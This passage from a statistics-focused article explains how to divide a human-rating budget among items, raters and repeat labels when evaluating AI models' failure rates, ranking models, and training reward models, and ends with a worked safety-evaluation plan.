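"Single" is the reliability of a single rater. For a target reliability of 0.80, the formula simplifies to 4 × (1 − single)/single. The table gives the resulting number of raters, rounded up.

| Single-rater reliability | Raters for 0.70 | Raters for 0.80 | Raters for 0.90 |
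|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 (psychiatrists, boundaries) | 25 | 42 | 95 |
| 0.27 (psychiatrists, all scales pooled) | 7 | 11 | 25 |
| 0.49 (running example, half of the items unsafe) | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.59 (WordSim-353) | 2 | 3 | 7 |

An imprecise estimate of single-rater reliability makes the required number of raters uncertain. For the psychiatrists' boundaries scale, the 95% interval for that reliability ran from 0.051 to 0.123, so a panel could need from 29 to 75 people to reach a reliability of 0.80.

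This calculation is appropriate when each item's score matters, such as when building a set of reference labels or deciding which conversations to escalate. When the goal is an average across items, it gives a far higher number of raters than necessary, because errors on individual items partly cancel.

### What each kind of spending buys

Suppose an evaluator wants a model's average score or failure rate. There are N responses, K ratings of each and R distinct raters, who each get an equal and random share of the work. Under the score model, the estimated average has the variance

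$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{bias}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NK}$$

The first term reflects which prompts happen to be in the test, and only adding more items reduces it. Only adding more raters reduces the second term. The third depends on the total number of ratings, however the evaluator divides them.

Suppose raters flag 10% of responses as failures. A single yes-or-no label then has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Suppose 0.036 of this comes from the items, 0.0036 from rater bias and 0.0504 from the residual. Single-rater reliability is then 0.036 / 0.09 = 0.40, and raters' reported failure rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, as in an earlier example.

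| Items | Ratings per item | Distinct raters | Total ratings | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 5,000 | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.7 points |

With five raters, using ten times as many items barely reduces the standard error, because nearly all of it comes from which five people were chosen. Spreading the original 1,000 ratings over 50 people cuts the standard error by more than half, but requires recruiting and training 50 people. The usual formula for a proportion leaves out rater bias and would give 0.9 points for 1,000 ratings, however many people made them.

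For a fixed number of ratings and raters, the variance is lowest with one rating per item. This changes if the items themselves are expensive, for example because an AI agent has to work for hours to produce each one. Minimizing the variance for a given total cost gives

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of an item}}{\text{cost of a rating}} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}}$$

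In the example, the ratio of variances is 1.4. If producing an item costs ten times as much as rating it, the best K is about 4.

### Ranking models

Comparing two models is easier than measuring one, because part of the error affects both equally. If the same rater judges both models' responses to the same prompt, the rater's severity and much of the prompt's difficulty cancel out of the difference between their scores. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) shows that, when errors are additive, using the same items for every model minimizes the variance of this difference. It also argues against rating the same response twice when estimating a model's average score.

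Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for accuracy. They consider two yes-or-no classifiers and a labeling budget that can be spent on one label for each of many items or on a majority vote of several labels for each of fewer items. If the budget is large enough, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. The proof does not cover smaller budgets, but a numerical search over nearly five billion such cases found no exception.

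In the running example, raters have a 15% error rate, so each label is right with probability q = 0.85. Label errors shrink the measured gap between two classifiers by a factor of 2q − 1, or 0.70. A majority of three raises that factor to 0.88, which makes the measured gap 1.26 times as wide. Using the same number of ratings to label three times as many items once each helps more, because it reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. For any q above one half, a majority of three makes the gap less than 1.5 times as wide, so labeling more items is always better in this comparison.

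The result fails when label errors favor the worse model. In the earlier example, model B was safer than model A but had a higher measured failure rate (9.4% against 7.3%). If the errors are independent, a majority vote of three raters gives 4.9% for B and 5.9% for A, which is the right order. Dorner and Hardt list two other exceptions: costly items, and evaluations where a model's exact error rate matters more than its rank.

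*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) supports this advice with real ratings. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents. Three translators rated every system's version of each document, with 15 systems for English to German and 13 for English to Chinese. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They counted a ranking as stable if every significant difference between systems in one simulated study pointed the same way in another.

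Rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document also roughly doubled stability for German, compared with assigning translations without restriction.

Riley and colleagues also recommend giving every rater an equal share of the work, but their evidence is mixed. Equal shares made the German rankings more stable and the Chinese rankings less stable. Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to noisy judgments of individual documents, because the raters agreed closely on the overall ranking but poorly on single documents. Equal shares still seem the safer default when estimating a failure rate, since they prevent one fast and unusually strict rater from dominating the estimate.

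The study covers only experts who knew their task well. It also measures whether a ranking repeats, not whether it is correct. Riley and colleagues weakly recommend rescaling each rater's scores to a common average and spread. Rescaling can help with rankings, but it removes the overall level that a failure rate measures.

### Measuring the spread of opinion

Studies that recommend many raters per item usually try to measure something else. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two models that score items as raters do. Model A's scores follow the same distribution as the raters' scores, and model B's follow a slightly distorted one. The paper then calculates p-values for A's advantage over B. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large advantage.

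One of their measures was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean score for an item and the raters' mean score. With a fixed total of ratings, p-values for this measure kept falling as the number of responses per item rose, in some cases to 100 or more. With 1,000 items, a significant result needed at least 25 raters per item. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters, adding items worked better than adding responses per item.

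Absolute error needs many raters because noise in an item's score always adds to the distance and never cancels. Suppose B scores every item 0.1 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, A is right on average, and individual scores from raters and models have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 1,000 items and one score each, the expected errors are 0.339 for A and 0.348 for B. The gap of 0.009 is smaller than its standard error of 0.010. With 10 items and 100 scores each, the expected errors are 0.034 and 0.100, and the gap of 0.066 is more than four times its standard error. (These figures are calculations.)

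Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran similar simulations for categorical labels in *Forest vs Tree*, using distributions fitted to real datasets. They measured accuracy by comparing a model's most common answer with the raters'. They also measured total variation, which compares the full split of answers and so distinguishes a 51–49 split from a 90–10 one. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant difference when model B was 30% noise, and the best number of raters per item at that budget. The last column is a calculation.

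| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings, raters per item | Total variation: total ratings, raters per item | Items that leaves for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500, with 1 | 1,000, with 120 | About 8 |
| DICES | 1,000, with 1 | 500, with 80 | About 6 |
| D3code (offensive language) | 2,500, with 2 | 1,000, with 140 | About 7 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250, with 1 | 250, with 40 | About 6 |
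| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500, with 100 | 250, with 240 | 1 |

Korn and Welty, two of the researchers, summarized the work for Google in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026). They conclude that it is better to add items when measuring accuracy against the majority vote, and to add raters per item, often to more than ten, when measuring the range of opinion. They also conclude that about 1,000 ratings can be enough.

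The last column shows why these designs are unsuitable for direct use with real models. A test of six conversations can work in the simulation because model B is worse on every item. Real models tend to fail on particular kinds of prompt, and six conversations would miss most of them. The simulated models also answer each item K times, so some of the benefit credited to more raters comes from sampling the models more often, which takes little compute. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the results by collecting new ratings.

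Adding more labels per item has diminishing returns, even when the goal is to measure the spread of opinion. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much extra labels on an item improve predictions of a panel's votes in three emotion datasets. In each dataset, the second additional label helped less than half as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget across all the items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 budget settings, significantly in 14. The paper limits this finding to those datasets, but it is a useful caution against concentrating labels when a project needs some information about every item.

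### When the same people rate many items

The simulations above treat every rating as if it came from a different rater, but real raters label many items and bring their habits to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters by resampling real ratings with and without the raters' identities.

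In their toxicity dataset, the same raters labeled all 20 comments in a batch. One method drew comments and then drew ratings separately for each comment, which broke the link between a strict rater's labels on different comments. The other preserved that link by drawing whole batches, then comments and raters within each batch. For DICES, the second method drew one set of raters and used them for all the conversations. In every case, model B was a copy of model A with a share of its responses replaced at random.

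| Data and measure | Share of B's responses replaced | Identities ignored | Identities kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 ratings | 2,500 ratings |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 20% | 1,000 ratings | 5,000 ratings |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 30% | 500 ratings | 1,000 ratings |
| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 ratings (p = 0.019) | 5,000 ratings (p = 0.045) |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 ratings | Not significant at any budget up to 50,000 |

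The fivefold increases are approximate because the researchers tested only nine budgets. Accuracy on the toxicity data became significant somewhere between 250 and 500 ratings with one method and between 1,000 and 2,500 with the other, so the true increase could be anywhere from two to ten times. The direction is still clear and follows from the variance formula. Ignoring rater identities treats R as the total number of ratings, which makes the bias term almost vanish.

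The best number of raters per item is less certain. For toxicity accuracy, it stayed at one with either method, but for DICES accuracy it was 40, whereas *Forest vs Tree* had found one. The difference may be partly because the toxicity data has few raters per comment, so drawing more ratings mostly repeats the same ones. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those for toxicity. The rule of favoring more items when measuring accuracy is therefore weaker for divisive conversations, where even the majority label is uncertain, than for items with a clear answer.

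Most of the disagreement among these studies comes from their different goals. Dorner and Hardt, and Riley and colleagues, wanted to know which model is better on average, so errors on single items could cancel. Homan and colleagues and *Forest vs Tree* also measured how closely a model reproduces people's opinions of each item, where an error in one item's estimated split does not cancel against an error in another's. The 2026 study adds the error from relying on the same people, which affects both goals. It recommends more raters per item, but for an average, the formula shows only that reducing the effect of rater bias takes more distinct raters, who do not all have to rate the same items.

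### One label or several per training pair

The argument for labeling each training pair only once is that a new pair teaches the model about a new prompt, while a second label only refines what it knows about an old one. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) tested this on image classification. Its method judges each rater by their agreement with the model being trained, as Cao and colleagues later did for preference labels. The paper proves that labeling many examples once beats labeling fewer examples several times if rater quality is above a threshold and unlabeled examples cost almost nothing. Experiments with simulated raters and real crowd workers supported this.

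Dorner and Hardt's theorem applies to comparing two finished reward models on held-out pairs, but not to training. They review other work on training, which has mixed results. One study found that more examples beat cleaner labels when fine-tuning language models with realistic label noise. Another found that repeated labels were better for some decision trees when labels were very noisy.

When a pair has several labels, reducing them to a majority vote discards information. For a close pair, the vote of three raters keeps 75% of the information that their separate labels carry about the reward gap, and the vote of five keeps 70%. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows that a model trained on majority labels cannot recover the true strength of preferences unless the developer knows how many raters voted and how their errors arise. Without that knowledge, the model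 exaggerates reward gaps, as it did earlier with panels of five.

Majority labels have a compensating advantage when the model of rater behavior is wrong. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2025) construct a classification problem in which a simple linear model describes the raters correctly on all but a small fraction of the data. Training on single labels can still produce the wrong predictor, even with unlimited data, while training on majority votes recovers the best linear predictor as the number of raters per item grows. The proof requires the most popular label to be the right one, so it doesn't cover mistakes that most raters share. It also gives little indication of how often large reward models run into this problem.

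Single labels are a poor choice in several other situations:

- Raters are barely better than chance, which puts them below the threshold in Khetan and colleagues' proof.
- Each rater labels only a few pairs, or the dataset does not record who labeled what, so nobody can estimate rater quality.
- Good prompts and responses are scarce or expensive, as with long medical conversations.
- The developer wants the reward model to learn how divided people are about particular responses.

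The best choice of labels also depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared weak labels at $0.10 each with high-quality labels at $1 each for fine-tuning on five yes-or-no tasks. Weak labels alone were best at $64 or less, a mixture was best from $256 to about $1,000, and high-quality labels alone were best above that. The dollar figures are specific to those tasks and prices, but the pattern is plausible for preference data, because a model that has already seen plenty of examples gains little from more noisy ones.

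A reasonable default for reward training is to collect one label on most pairs and several on a random sample of perhaps 5% to 10%. The developer can use the sample to measure reliability and check each rater against others, then collect extra labels where the reward model does badly. Liu and colleagues did something similar when building the Skywork reward models. For each human-checked pair that their current model misjudged, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs for new labels, and fewer for pairs that it judged correctly with high confidence. Language models supplied those labels, using human-labeled pairs as examples, but a developer could choose pairs for human raters in the same way.

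### Planning a safety evaluation

The right number of ratings depends on what the evaluator will do with the labels.

| Use | Ratings per item | Where to spend the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | 1 | More prompts, with one rater judging every model's response to a prompt |
| Absolute failure rate | 1, with 3 or more on a random sample | More distinct raters and an outside check of accuracy |
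| Rare failures | 1, then 2 more on every flagged response | Looking for missed failures among the responses that passed |
| Spread of opinion | 10 or more | Raters from all the groups whose views matter |
| Reward training | 1, with several on a sample | New pairs, especially where the reward model errs |
| Reference labels for single items | From the Spearman-Brown formula | Clearer instructions |

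Rating only the flagged responses again is efficient when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are failures, and raters catch 85% of them and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. They flag 283 responses in the first round, for a measured failure rate of 2.8%. Rating each flagged response twice more takes only 566 ratings, and if errors are independent, a majority of the three ratings labels 91 responses as failures, or 0.9%. This is close to the true 1% partly because the remaining false alarms offset some of the missed failures. Finding the 15 failures missed in the first round is much harder, since they are among more than 9,700 responses that passed.

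The figures in this example are invented but plausible. A developer can pay for 6,000 ratings and wants to know whether a new model fails less often than the old one, and how often the new model fails.

#### The pilot: 1,200 ratings

In the pilot, ten raters each judge the same 120 responses, half from each model. Dorner and Hardt advise labeling a small sample several times in this way before building a large test set. If the disagreements reveal a vague rule, the developer should rewrite the rule and repeat part of the pilot.

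The analysis of variance behind the ICC gives mean squares of 0.410 for items, 0.482 for raters and 0.050 for the residual. The variance components follow:

- Items: (0.410 − 0.050) / 10 = 0.036
- Rater bias: (0.482 − 0.050) / 120 = 0.0036
- Residual: 0.050

The earlier example uses these values, a single-rater reliability of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 6 points between raters' failure rates. Ten raters give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation, and the true value could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 points. If the absolute rate matters, plans for the main round should allow for 11.

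#### The main round: 4,000 ratings

The table compares ways to allocate 4,000 ratings, with approximate 95% margins of error. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' item values across prompts.

| Design | New model's failure rate | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 prompts, one rating per response, 20 raters who judge both models | ±2.9 points | ±1.6 points |
| The same with only 5 raters | ±5.4 | ±1.6 |
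| 667 prompts, three ratings per response, 20 raters who judge both models | ±3.2 | ±2.0 |
| Separate prompts and 10 separate raters for each model | ±3.9 | ±5.6 |

The first design is best for both purposes. Collecting three ratings per response would reduce precision only slightly, so a developer who also needs dependable labels for individual responses could reasonably choose that instead. Using separate raters for each model would be a serious mistake, because a 3-point difference between the models could not be told apart from differences between the raters.

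Each of the 20 raters gets 100 randomly chosen prompts and judges both responses to each, in random order and without knowing which model wrote them. No rater should judge all the prompts on a topic. If the developer uses panels, their members should rotate, as in the German translation study, where seven raters worked in overlapping groups of three. The overlap connects all the raters, so a strict group isn't mistaken for a difficult set of documents.

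The margins for the difference are based on the assumption that each rater is equally strict with both models. The pilot can reveal a large departure from this assumption, because every pilot rater judged responses from both models. If the gap between the models varied from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin would grow from ±1.6 to about ±2.1.

#### Disputed and doubtful responses: 800 ratings

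Suppose raters flag 200 of the new model's 2,000 responses. The developer randomly selects 100 of the flagged responses and 300 of the 1,800 that passed, and collects two more ratings of each. Re-rating only flagged responses would lower the measured failure rate, because it would remove false alarms without recovering any missed failures.

If the majority confirms 60 of the 100 flags and overturns 5 of the 300 passes, the estimated rate is

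$$0.10 \times \frac{60}{100} + 0.90 \times \frac{5}{300} = 7.5\%$$

The first-round figure was 10%. Sampling in the second round adds a margin of about ±1.6 points. Most of that margin comes from the responses that passed, so they get most of the ratings. The 7.5% is the rate a majority of three such raters would report. It still includes the errors those raters share, so some of these responses also need an expert review or a factual check.

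When a label is the majority of three ratings, the third is needed only if the first two disagree. Collecting it only then produces the same labels and, in the running example, lowers the average number of ratings per item from 3 to 2.26.

#### The report

The developer should publish the single-rater reliability of 0.40, which describes the 4,000 main labels, and the pooled reliability of about 0.67 for an average of three ratings. The pooled figure comes from the Spearman-Brown formula and is only approximate for the majority labels in the follow-up. Readers also need the number of distinct raters, the variance components, and intervals that account for rater bias. Ignoring rater bias would give a first-round failure rate of 10% ± 1.3 points, when the correct margin is ±2.9. Releasing the individual ratings with anonymous rater identifiers would let others check these figures and try other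 ways of combining the labels.
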